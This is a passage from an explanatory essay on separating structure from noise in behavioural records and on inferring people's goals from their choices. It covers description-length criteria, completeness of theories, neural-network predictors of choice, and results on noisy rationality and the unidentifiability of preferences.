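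The smallest model for which the two parts total about K(x) contains all the structure in x, and the rest is noise. *Meaningful Information* identifies the sophistication of x with the length of this model. A record of 1,000 coin flips is complex, but its sophistication is almost certainly close to zero because there is no structure to describe. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) notes the same of random strings in general.

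Unfortunately, this measure finds almost no structure in any record we are likely to meet. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, shows that the total is already near its minimum with a very simple model unless x contains a lot of information about which programs halt. An ordinary process, even one with random inputs, is extremely unlikely to produce a record with much of that information. The simple model can be the set of everything that programs of a certain length print before some enormous but easily described time limit. The tea record is a typical member of such a set, but the set has nothing to do with tea. The theorem holds only up to small additive terms that may well be larger than 90 bits, so it doesn't contradict the drops at 40 and 90. For a much longer record with a much richer rule, though, the uninformative set would do as well as the rule. Epstein concludes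 that two-part descriptions need a restricted class of models.

Records with high sophistication exist, but we could never identify one with certainty. Finzi and colleagues point out that, by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's, no formal system can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, which is often no more than a few thousand bits.

### Noise for an observer with limited time

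A time limit excludes the uninformative set, because nobody could run all those programs. Finzi and colleagues therefore consider only models that can compute probabilities and produce samples within a time T. For a random source X, they take the program P that minimises

|P| + expected value of log2 (1 / P(X)).

They call the length of this program the epiplexity of X, short for epistemic complexity, and the expected surprise of X under the program its time-bounded entropy. Both can also be defined for an observer who has other data. If no better rule runs in time, the tea drinker's record has an epiplexity of about 90 bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 139 bits given the sleep diary. Without the diary, they are about 40 and 469 bits.

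The division between rule and noise now depends on T. If a person's coffee choices follow the tides, the pattern counts as noise until T is long enough to calculate the tides.

Pseudorandom behaviour is the extreme case, in which nearly all of the output counts as noise for observers limited to polynomial time. Finzi and colleagues consider a secure generator, assuming one exists, that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits. They prove that, for these observers, the time-bounded entropy of the output lies between n - 2 - nε and n + c, and its epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that an efficient test might have in telling the output from coin flips.

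The speed priors give a high weight to a short, fast program that contains the generator and the person's memorised 256-bit seed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a source whose seed is still random. If the seed is fixed, a program that contains it predicts the record with certainty, and the definition counts all 256 bits as structure. Epiplexity thus measures what a fast observer could learn about people who use such generators, not how hard it is to find the short program behind one person's record.

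Since nobody can search all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In one method, the network forecasts each item before learning from it. They estimate how much the network has learned by taking its total surprise during training and subtracting the trained network's total surprise on the same data. We can do the same for the tea drinker with a learner who doesn't know at the start how often the person chooses coffee. Each morning, this learner forecasts coffee with probability (coffees so far + 1) / (mornings so far + 2). The learner's total surprise is 474 bits, five more than for someone who already knew the rate. The difference is less than 40 bits because we gave the learner the form of the rule, which left only the rate to learn.

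Finzi and colleagues say this method separates structure from noise heuristically, and they also give a more rigorous method that is harder to carry out. They report that the epiplexity of a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than its random content.

### Measuring the flexibility of a model

Researchers who study real choices usually start with a few models that have adjustable parameters, such as a person's aversion to risk. Given Epstein's result, the class of models needs to be restricted, and restricting it also makes the description lengths computable. Schmidhuber complains, however, that practical uses of minimum description length involve many ad hoc decisions of this kind.

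The penalty on a model then has to reflect its flexibility. Two common criteria, AIC and BIC, add a fixed penalty for each parameter. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, instead considers every data set that the experiment could have produced and finds the highest probability that the model could give each one under any choice of parameters. The penalty is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. For "tea with some fixed probability" over 1,000 mornings, it is about 5.3 bits, close to the five bits that the learner needed. A model that could fit every record perfectly would give each of the 2^1000 records a probability of 1, so its penalty would be 1,000 bits, the same as for the literal list.

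Cueva tested this penalty on two theories of how people value gambles, each with two parameters. In expected utility theory, the value of money can rise more slowly as the amount grows. In the dual theory, people value money in proportion to its amount but distort the probabilities. Cueva simulated 10,000 experiments under each theory, with noisy valuations of 50 lotteries, and checked how often each criterion picked the theory that had produced the data.

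| Criterion | Correct when expected utility was true | Correct when the dual theory was true |
|---|---|---|
| AIC or BIC | 48% | over 99% |
| Cross-validation | 68% | over 99% |
| Minimum description length | 99% | 99% |

AIC and BIC penalized expected utility and the dual theory equally, so they often selected the dual theory for data that expected utility had produced, because it fit the noise. Cueva's penalty was about 2.7 bits for expected utility and 7.4 for the dual theory, and that small difference was enough to correct the bias. The penalty also depends on the experiment. If the payoffs hardly vary, a parameter that describes attitudes to money has little effect on the predictions and adds little to the penalty.

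Simulations show that the criterion works when one of the candidates is true, which is rarely the case with people. Cueva also reanalysed real experiments. In one, participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. The best theory that only listed the permitted choices was right more often than expected from the number of choices it permitted, but it still lengthened the description of the data. Only the versions that allowed for noise, by giving every choice some probability, compressed the data, even though they were slightly more complex.

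### How much of a choice is predictable

A model that is wrong half the time may have missed a pattern, or there may be none to find. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose to tell these cases apart with a table. The table has one row for each combination of circumstances in the data, and its forecast for a row is the average or most common response in that row. With enough observations per row, no other forecaster with the same information can do noticeably better. The table's error on new data is therefore an estimate of the unpredictable share, and the completeness of a model is

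(naive error - model's error) / (naive error - table's error),

where the naive error comes from a crude forecast such as a random guess.

They applied this to three kinds of behaviour. In the first, students in Zurich named the sure payment they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. The second was the first move in a two-player game with three actions for each player. In the third, people tried to imitate eight flips of a fair coin, and the task was to forecast the last flip from the first seven. The errors below are average squared errors for the lotteries and the flips, and the share of wrong forecasts for the games.

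| Behaviour | Data | Naive error | Best model's error | Table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | 8,906 answers from 179 people | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games with no clearly inferior action | 16,660 moves in 359 games | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games where one action is much the best reply to random play | 9,243 moves in 175 games | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
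| Imitating coin flips | 21,975 strings | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The best model for lotteries was cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. Its error was large, but no other model could have reduced it much further. Expected utility theory achieved only 11% of the possible reduction in error. The people who imitated coin flips were almost unpredictable, since even the table reduced the error by only about 2%. Existing models achieved only a seventh of that reduction, while a table based on just the number of heads so far achieved 59%, so the models had missed some fairly simple structure.

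These figures depend on what the forecaster may observe. Suppose the naive forecast for the tea drinker is a 50% chance of coffee, with a squared error of 0.25. Without sleep data, the table has a single row and an error of 0.09. The rule "tea with probability 0.9" has the same error, so it is 100% complete. With sleep data, the table has two rows and its error drops to about 0.02, so the same rule is only 69% complete.

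The lottery table made the same forecast for everyone, so differences between people counted as noise. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to a few of the lotteries, the table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. The comparison is rough because the second figure comes from a different selection of people and lotteries, but it suggests that a sizeable part of the "irreducible" error was stable variation between people.

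A model may also be complete because it can fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (*How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, 2020) generate random data sets that satisfy only basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less, and fit the model to each. The model's restrictiveness is its average error on these data sets, relative to the error of a naive forecast. A model that fits them all perfectly has a restrictiveness of zero.

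Prospect theory was not very restrictive, even with only three parameters, so its 95% is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. A version with just the two parameters for distorted probabilities did nearly as well on the real data and was substantially more restrictive. The model of games, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason, fitted most of the random data sets badly and the real data much better, so it seems to have captured something specific to people. An even simpler model, in which everyone makes a noisy best reply to random play, was more restrictive and more accurate.

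Completeness and restrictiveness can favour different models, and Fudenberg and colleagues do not say how to weigh them against each other. Cueva converts both into code lengths, which puts the gain in fit and the penalty for flexibility in the same units. On the data from the Zurich students, his criterion also ranked simple models of distorted probabilities above fuller versions of prospect theory.

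### Using neural networks to find the limit

The table works only when the same circumstances recur many times. In a task where people learn from experience, each choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. With two options that each either give a reward or don't, there are 4^20, or about a trillion, possible histories of 20 trials, so almost every row would be empty. Researchers can use a flexible neural network instead of the table, but the network's error is only an upper limit on the unpredictable share, just as the size of a compressed file is only an upper limit on K.

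Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, limited a recurrent network's memory to a few numbers, one per unit. The network updates these numbers after each trial and uses them to predict the next choice. They fitted such networks to the choices of animals and people in six tasks where the rewards for each option changed over time, and compared them with standard models of learning.

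For monkeys, rats and mice, networks with one to four units predicted choices better than every standard model and about as well as larger networks. The human data came from 1,010, 918 and 1,961 people in three tasks, with 150 to 200 trials each. The best networks for these data had 5 to 20 units, and networks with 50 units did about as well. Even networks with two to four units outperformed the standard models that tracked the same number of quantities.

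Even a network with only one or two units has a long description, with 40 to 80 parameters compared with 2 to 10 for a standard model. As with the sleep rule, the extra complexity is justified only when the record is long enough. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials from each subject to outperform the standard models. For shorter records, Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on all subjects together, then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for each individual. In one mouse for which they report details, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

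Ji-An and colleagues have indirect evidence about how much of their subjects' choices is unpredictable. If adding units to a network doesn't improve its forecasts, the remaining error may be noise. On data from simulated learners, the small networks predicted as well as the models that had generated the data, which suggests that the method can reach the limit of predictability. With real subjects, forecasts may also stop improving because there are too few trials to train a larger network. This is how Ji-An and colleagues explain why extra units sometimes made the forecasts worse.

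The networks found regularities that earlier models had treated as noise. After a monkey chose an option and got no reward, the value it assigned to that option drifted towards the value it assigned to the other option, whereas standard models let the value drift towards zero. Making this one change to a standard model brought it close to the two-unit network.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, instead used a very large network. They adapted Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with about 70 billion parameters, to predict people's responses in psychology experiments described in words. The data covered 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They trained the model, called Centaur, on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

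Centaur's average surprisal was about 0.63 bits per response, against 0.81 for established models of the individual tasks and 0.84 for Llama without the extra training. It beat the established models in all but one experiment. It also did better on some tasks it hadn't seen. These included a familiar task with a new cover story and a choice among three options, when its training had included only choices with two options or with more than three.

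Centaur had an advantage in the comparison because its input included each participant's earlier responses in the session, so it could adapt to that person's habits. The established models used a single set of parameters for all participants. Some also learned from earlier trials, but they could not adjust to how quickly a particular person learned. Part of the 0.18-bit difference may therefore come from adapting to differences between people rather than from a better account of how people choose.

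Centaur also looks much worse if we count its length. An advantage of 0.18 or 0.19 bits per choice adds up to about two million bits over all 10.7 million choices. Binz and colleagues added roughly 100 million parameters to Llama, and storing these at 16 bits each would take over 1.6 billion bits, even if we treat Llama itself as background knowledge and leave it out of the count. Finzi and colleagues warn that storing a network's parameters can greatly overstate what it has learned, and recommend counting the surprisal of its training data as it learns instead. That would be possible for Centaur, which went through the training data only once, and would give a much lower figure. Centaur's accuracy shows that established models miss predictable behaviour, but without that calculation it doesn't show that Centaur is the better explanation by minimum description length.

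Response times provide some evidence that the uncertainty left in Centaur's forecasts corresponds to something in people. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when the entropy of their response is higher. Binz and colleagues compared nearly four million response times with the entropy of each model's forecasts. Statistical models based on Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 77% for the established models and 75% for Llama. These percentages include average differences between groups in the data, so the differences between the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

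A large network may be most useful for showing where a short rule fails. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, who differed in reliability, had rated them positively. Binz and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. It suggested, among other things, that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted better than the three in the original study. Its AIC was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for the large network Centaur, where lower is better.

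Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people picked the product with fewer positive ratings when a more reliable expert favoured it. Replacing the strict two-step rule with a weighted average of its two steps lowered the AIC to 71.7. Most of the first rule's errors were therefore not noise. The new rule fits in a sentence, and it predicted these choices as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters.

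## Explaining behaviour by goals and planning

The rule that people weigh experts' ratings by reliability predicts which product they pick, even if we leave out their goal of getting a good product. Including the goal wouldn't have improved the forecasts in that experiment. But if there were no ratings and people could try both products at home, the rule would no longer apply, and we could still use the goal to predict their choice.

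### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define the parts of an explanation by goals. A policy π gives the action a person takes in each situation. A reward function R assigns a number between -1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and so states what the person wants. A planner p is the process that turns those wants into actions, with whatever skill, bias and forgetfulness the person has. It takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is a decomposition of π if

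p(R) = π.

Suppose the tea drinker always has coffee after a short night and tea otherwise. In one decomposition, coffee has the higher reward after a short night, and the planner always picks the drink with the higher reward. In another, tea has the higher reward every morning, but the planner mistakenly picks coffee after a short night. Both give the same policy and therefore the same forecasts. But a friend who wanted to help would put the coffee within reach after a short night if they believed the first, and hide it if they believed the second.

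Armstrong and Mindermann list several reasons to want a reward function as well as a policy. Copying a person's policy also copies their mistakes, so the copier can't do better than that person. A reward function can carry over to a new environment, and it is easier to interpret. It is also usually much shorter than the policy.

Describing behaviour by a goal and a planner can take far fewer bits than listing every action. Suppose someone is walking to a café in a town of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. A table of their policy, which gives the direction they take from each square, needs two bits per square to choose among four directions, or two million bits in total. Naming the café's square takes 20 bits, and a program that finds the shortest route on a known map might take a few hundred more. If a road closes, the program can work out a new route from the new map, while many entries in the table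 become wrong. However, the goal and planner save bits only compared with the table. The route-finding program with the café's square filled in is itself a program for the policy, so the policy's shortest program can't be much longer than the goal and planner together.

How well a goal predicts new choices depends on how we describe it. Knowing only that someone values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 doesn't tell us how much they value cocoa. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an observer has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. If we know that someone likes tea because it is hot and mild, we can make a reasonable guess about cocoa. He thinks that simple utility functions, which play the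 same role as reward functions, have hidden these connections between values.

### When "agent" is the better description

We can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal, even a falling stone that "wants" to reach the ground. When we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the physical stance. When we take his intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent that chooses based on its beliefs and desires.

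Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two stances on three examples. The goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. The intentional stance can therefore be useful even for a system that doesn't plan when it acts.

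Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They start with a probability of one half that the system is an agent and one half that it is a device, meaning something that maps inputs directly to outputs. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | record) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability that all the agent explanations together give to the record, and D is the same for the device explanations. In the most general version, each device has the weight 2^-length, as in Solomonoff's prior. An agent explanation consists of a utility function and an error rate ε. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 - ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest. Since nobody knows ε in advance, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1.

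The experiments use much simpler priors. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanations have four possible goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. A device's moves depend only on the kind of square in front of it and its last move, which makes 24 possible contexts. The device explanation estimates from the record how often each move follows each context. The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths, and the table gives the surprise in bits under both explanations.

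| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | 93 | 44 |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

The evidence strongly favours the device explanation for the circles and the walls. Orseau and colleagues give inconsistent figures for its lead on the walls, which work out at about 25 and 37 bits, but either is overwhelming. The two explanations are nearly tied for the random path because its four possible moves are equally likely, so each move carries two bits and neither explanation did better than guessing.

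The clumsy path to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the efficient path to the magenta one, with odds in favour of agency of nearly 100,000 to one compared with about 940 to one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and a device that responds only to what is in front of it would rarely get there. Counting only mistakes would reverse the ranking.

For the path that changes direction, the result depends on which agents we allow. The agent explanation takes 44 bits if the agent may change its goal, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. If the goal must stay fixed, the agent explanation takes 133 bits and does worse than the device explanation. The agent explanations also include a map and the best route to each balloon, while the devices have neither. The odds therefore compare two particular families of models, and a device with access to its position might have done better.

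With this method, three explanations of the tea record without the sleep diary tie exactly, at 474 bits of surprise each. The first is a device with a single context, which has to learn the rate of coffee. The second is an agent who wants tea and has an unknown error rate ε. The third is an agent who wants coffee and gets it wrong 90% of the time, which is possible because ε can be anything up to 1. Excluding error rates above one half would rule out the coffee goal, but the tea agent and the device would still tie. A goal improves on a plain habit only if it explains choices in many different situations.

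The agent explanation's advantage over device explanations is limited if the devices have a universal prior. One of the devices is a planner with the goal written into it. If that planner takes 500 bits, the device explanations can never fall more than about 500 bits behind, however long the record gets. Orseau and colleagues point out that a speed prior weakens this limit, because it also penalises the device for the time it spends planning. Their scheme doesn't penalise agents for planning time, so with a speed prior for devices, everything might look like an agent. As a possible remedy, they suggest weighting a utility function of length ℓ by 2^(-2ℓ) instead of 2^-ℓ.

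Doubling the length of an agent's goal has the same form as the double penalty in S_Fast, but here its only purpose is to handicap agents, and nothing shows that two is the right factor. If planning takes 2^40 steps, S_Kt penalises the device by 40 bits. Doubling a 40-bit goal would cancel this penalty exactly, but doubling a 200-bit goal would give devices an unjustified 160-bit advantage. Penalising agents for their planning time too would be more consistent.

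*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how goal-directed a behaviour is, without comparing the goal-based explanation to a rival one that treats the system as a device. If a mouse goes to whichever side the cheese is on, the method models the mouse as maximising some function of whether it gets the cheese, and checks how well this predicts its moves. The observer has to propose the cheese as the goal first, and the method does not explain how the observer arrives at that goal.

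### Weighting goals by complexity

Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, argues that human values are too complex to write out by hand and proposes a general framework for estimating them from behaviour. A Bayesian estimate needs a prior over goals and an account of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues suggest combining Solomonoff's prior over reward functions with their error rate ε, which they note would amount to running Hutter's AIXI in reverse. A constant error rate makes all wrong actions equally likely, so someone who prefers tea would be as likely to drink vinegar by mistake as coffee.

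Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, asks what preferences any physical object has. He models the world as a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life. He treats each utility function u as the hypothesis that someone chose the object x to maximise u, and uses Bayes' rule to find its probability, P(u | x). For the prior P(u), he suggests Solomonoff's prior, applied to descriptions of goals. The likelihood, P(x | u), is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with the goal u would pick x. Such a chooser can make mistakes, but Oesterheld gives no formula for how likely they are. He notes that philosophers still disagree about what a rational choice is.

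The two factors rule out different kinds of bad explanation. Almost any object increases entropy, so a chooser who wanted more entropy could have picked almost anything, and P(x | u) is tiny for each particular object. A goal written to fit the data, such as "that these 1,000 drinks occur in exactly this order", would give the tea record a probability of 1, but it takes 1,000 bits to state and so does no better than the literal list.

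Oesterheld wants to formalize preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. He therefore averages over all utility functions, weighted by P(u | x), instead of picking the most probable goal, and then adds up the results for every object that ever exists. This sum is incomputable because it contains Solomonoff's prior. Oesterheld warns that some kind of trivial object with trivial preferences might dominate the sum, and the incomputability makes that hard to check.

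Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, compares the complexity of a policy with that of a goal. In one of her definitions, a policy has at least g bits of goal-directed intelligence if there is a utility function and a set of beliefs such that every policy that does at least as well by them is at least g bits more complex than the utility function and beliefs combined. This definition needs no separate model of mistakes, because mistakes lower a policy's expected utility and so make it easier for a simple policy to do as well.

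The tea drinker scores about zero. If the utility function rewards tea, "always drink tea" does better than the person and is no more complex than the utility function. A strong go player would score highly if every policy that won as often were far longer than the rules of the game. But if complexity means program length alone, this fails for perfect play, because a program that tries every possible continuation is short, although it would take an absurdly long time to move. Without a speed penalty, the measure would therefore give a low score to the best possible player, which is a better reason for the penalty than most of those considered earlier. In the discussion of *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy accepts a similar objection to a later measure. She expects the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model, and thinks a realistic one would have to account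 for computation.

### Noisy rationality

The most common model of mistakes makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones. Under noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = e^(α × U(a)) / sum over all actions b of e^(α × U(b)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of a, and α measures how consistently the person chooses. If α is zero, all actions are equally likely. As α grows, the person picks the best action more and more reliably.

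With only tea and coffee to choose from, dividing one probability by the other gives

P(tea) / P(coffee) = e^(α × (U(tea) - U(coffee))).

The tea drinker's ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so α times the difference in utility must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. The record determines only this product, since a difference of 0.22 with α = 10 gives tea on 90% of mornings, and so does a difference of 22 with α = 0.1. Someone who slightly prefers tea and chooses consistently therefore looks the same as someone who badly wants tea and chooses erratically. Observing more mornings would give a more exact estimate of the product but would not separate its two factors.

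The scale of a reward function may not matter for a single person. Armstrong and Mindermann regard it as harmless that multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the best actions unchanged. But the scale matters when we compare people. Oesterheld notes that u and 2u represent the same preferences, but that 2u counts for twice as much when we add up utilities. If two guests each choose tea 90% of the time and only one cup is left, the host can't use noisy rationality to work out who wants it more.

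Observing more choices can at least show how strong one preference is relative to another. Suppose the person picks tea only half the time when it takes six minutes longer to make than coffee. The two options must have equal utility, whatever α is, so the six-minute wait cancels out the preference for tea.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) extends this idea to decisions between two options where the person doesn't know how things will turn out. The observer wants to learn how the person trades off one kind of mistake against the other. The host in the earlier example loses 1 unit by wasting a pot of coffee and 20 by having none when the guest wants it, so they should brew whenever the chance that the guest wants coffee is above 1/21, or 4.8%. An observer who sees the host brew at 6% but not at 4% can infer that going without coffee is between 16 and 24 times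 as bad as wasting a pot. If the host always knew what the guest wanted, they would never make either mistake, and an observer could learn nothing about the trade-off from their choices.

The general result is that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. Uncertainty even makes it possible to identify the exact trade-off of someone who doesn't decide optimally. But the theory covers only separate yes-or-no decisions and assumes the observer already knows which two mistakes the person is weighing.

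### Mistakes that repeat

Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that allowing for noise improves the fit to human behaviour on various data sets. Cueva's reanalysis of the prisoner's dilemma supports this. But a good fit on average doesn't show that the errors are random, and most of the first rule's errors in the product experiment were not random.

When errors have a pattern, a model of noisy rationality can predict well and still get the goal wrong. Suppose the tea drinker would rather have coffee but wrongly believes that it causes their headaches, and so drinks tea on 900 of the 1,000 mornings. An observer who assumes accurate beliefs and random errors would expect someone who prefers coffee to pick tea at most half the time. Under that explanation, the choices carry at least 1,000 bits of surprise. They carry only 469 bits if the drinker prefers tea, with a product of 2.2, so the odds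 favour the wrong goal by at least 2^531 to one.

The calculation wrongly treats the 900 mornings as 900 independent pieces of evidence, when a single false belief explains the choice on all of them. A longer record only makes the observer more certain of the mistaken explanation. The observer can't detect the mistake from the forecasts either, since "tea with probability 0.9" is as accurate as before. The explanation's predictions fail only when the situation changes, for example when a doctor tells the person that coffee isn't to blame.

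*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wants to quit. A model may predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value.

### Inferring particular biases

Evans and colleagues keep the formula for noisy rationality but add two systematic departures from good planning. Agents can have false or uncertain beliefs, and they can discount hyperbolically, so that a reward at delay d is worth 1 / (1 + kd) of its immediate value, where k is a constant. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

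Such an agent's behaviour depends on whether it foresees its own change of mind. Suppose a doughnut worth 8 units is three steps away, and a vegetarian meal worth 15 is two steps beyond it. With k = 1 and one unit of delay per step, the discounted values at the start are 8/4 = 2 for the doughnut and 15/6 = 2.5 for the meal.

- A naive agent expects to go on valuing things as it does now, so it sets off for the meal. At the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 8 and the meal, two steps away, only 5. It stops and eats the doughnut.
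- A sophisticated agent knows it would give in at the shop. If another route reaches the meal in six steps without passing the shop, the meal is worth 15/7 = 2.14 by that route. This is still more than 2, so the agent takes the detour.

Evans and colleagues use this model to infer the agent's utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or without discounting) from its path through a small grid of restaurants. They give each unknown an independent uniform prior over a limited range, so neither program length nor running time affects the result. Then they calculate which combinations best explain the path.

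According to the model, an agent that heads for a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way must be either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, it must value the café more than the doughnuts, since it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist them. A longer route to the café has more possible explanations, since the agent may be avoiding the doughnuts or may have been heading for a noodle shop that it didn't know was closed.

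In a third example, the agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and takes the long way to the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, even though it chose doughnuts more often, and this rises if high levels of noise are given a lower prior probability. Without time inconsistency, the model infers a preference for doughnuts and attributes the trip to the café to noise. The detour is strong evidence because an agent that simply preferred doughnuts would have had to make several unlikely moves in a row. Likewise, if the tea drinker gave away all their tea on Sunday night to have coffee during the week, that would be better evidence of what they want than several mornings of tea.

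Evans and colleagues also showed such paths to people. In one experiment, 120 participants rated explanations of the first two paths, knowing that the agent had been to the café before and had accurate beliefs. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 participants wrote their own explanations without that background. For each path, their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above time inconsistency for both the participants and the model. They ranked higher in the model because temptation fits these paths only if the utilities lie in a narrow range.

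For the example with three trips, 54% of 50 participants thought the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but that figure is a degree of belief rather than a share of people. They also report a margin of 7 points on the 54%, so the participants may have been evenly divided. Still, the result shows that many people don't assume someone's most frequent choice is the one they like best.

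These experiments test whether the model's inferences about others match people's. They can't show whether it infers the right goal, because the agents were drawings on a grid and had no real goals to check the answer against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. The method can also find only the biases that someone has built into it. If a real person avoided the café because they misremembered a bad meal there, a model limited to discounting, false beliefs about opening hours and noise would have to attribute their absence to one of those or to a dislike of the food.

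## The argument that neither simplicity nor speed identifies a person's goals

Evans and colleagues could infer goals from paths through a grid because they allowed only six kinds of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that none of the six was anti-rational, that is, tried to get as little reward as possible. Even then, the paths sometimes showed only that the agent was either very noisy or naive. A very noisy agent looks the same as one that hardly cares which restaurant it reaches, so the paths narrowed down the pair of planner and reward function more than the reward function itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations could not replace such a list of planners, even if it also took running time into account.

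### Any goal fits any behaviour

The argument starts with an observer who knows far more than a real one could. The observer knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. The policy is deterministic and depends only on the current situation. Further observation is pointless because the observer can already predict everything the person would do. The only remaining question is which pairs (p, R) satisfy p(R) = π.

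Every reward function R belongs to such a pair, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns π turns R into π. Complete knowledge of the policy therefore rules out no goals, although it does rule out planners that cannot produce π from any reward function.

This is a problem for any helper who wants to act on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, which is the most reward any course of action could bring the person minus the reward the chosen course brings. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst courses of action, and call that gap G. Let V be the total reward the helper's course brings under R.

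- If the person wants R, the regret is the best total minus V.
- If the person wants -R, the worst course becomes the best one, and the regret is V minus the worst total.

The two regrets add up to G, so at least one is G/2 or more. Both R and -R fit the observed policy, so nothing the helper learns from the policy can bring the worst-case regret below half the maximum.

Suppose a host has to serve the tea drinker for 1,000 mornings, and the drink the person really wants is worth 1 unit and the other -1. A host who always serves tea has a regret of either 0 or 2,000. A host who serves each drink half the time has a regret of 1,000 in both cases. The host can't guarantee a regret below 1,000, however long they watch the person at breakfast.

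*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had already proved the bound for an agent whose reward readings may be false. For example, a robot that gets high readings both in the shower and from baking cakes can't tell which reading is corrupt. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that extending the theorem to preferences had taken little work, and advised them to put more emphasis on the claim about simplicity.

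That seems the right emphasis, because a worst-case bound treats every compatible goal as possible. Someone who finds it absurd that the person hates tea but drinks it through a perfectly consistent error will not worry about the worst case. What computer scientists call "no free lunch" theorems usually no longer apply once simple hypotheses get more weight than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this one still applies even then.

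### Three pairs built from the policy

They construct three pairs that reproduce the policy exactly but that nobody would accept as an account of what a person wants.

- In the habit pair, the planner returns π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is zero for everything.
- In the greedy pair, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.
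- In the mirror pair, the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives -1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.

All three contain a program for π and very little more. How much more depends on the programming language. In a language that Armstrong and Mindermann would call reasonable, each of several routine operations takes at most a small constant number of bits, c. These operations include writing the greedy planner or the zero reward, joining a planner to a reward function, turning a program for π into the habit planner or the greedy reward function, reversing the sign of a pair, and running a planner on a reward function to recover the policy.

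Let ℓ be the length of the shortest program for π. In a reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs takes at most ℓ + 4c bits. No compatible pair can be shorter than ℓ - c bits, because running its planner on its reward function gives π. The degenerate pairs are therefore within 5c bits of the shortest compatible pair.

The reversal in the mirror pair works for every other pair too. For any planner p, let -p be the planner that does with R what p would do with -R. Then -p applied to -R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the lengths of the two descriptions differ by at most c bits. So even if an observer found the right planner and goal, a pair with the opposite goal would be about equally simple.

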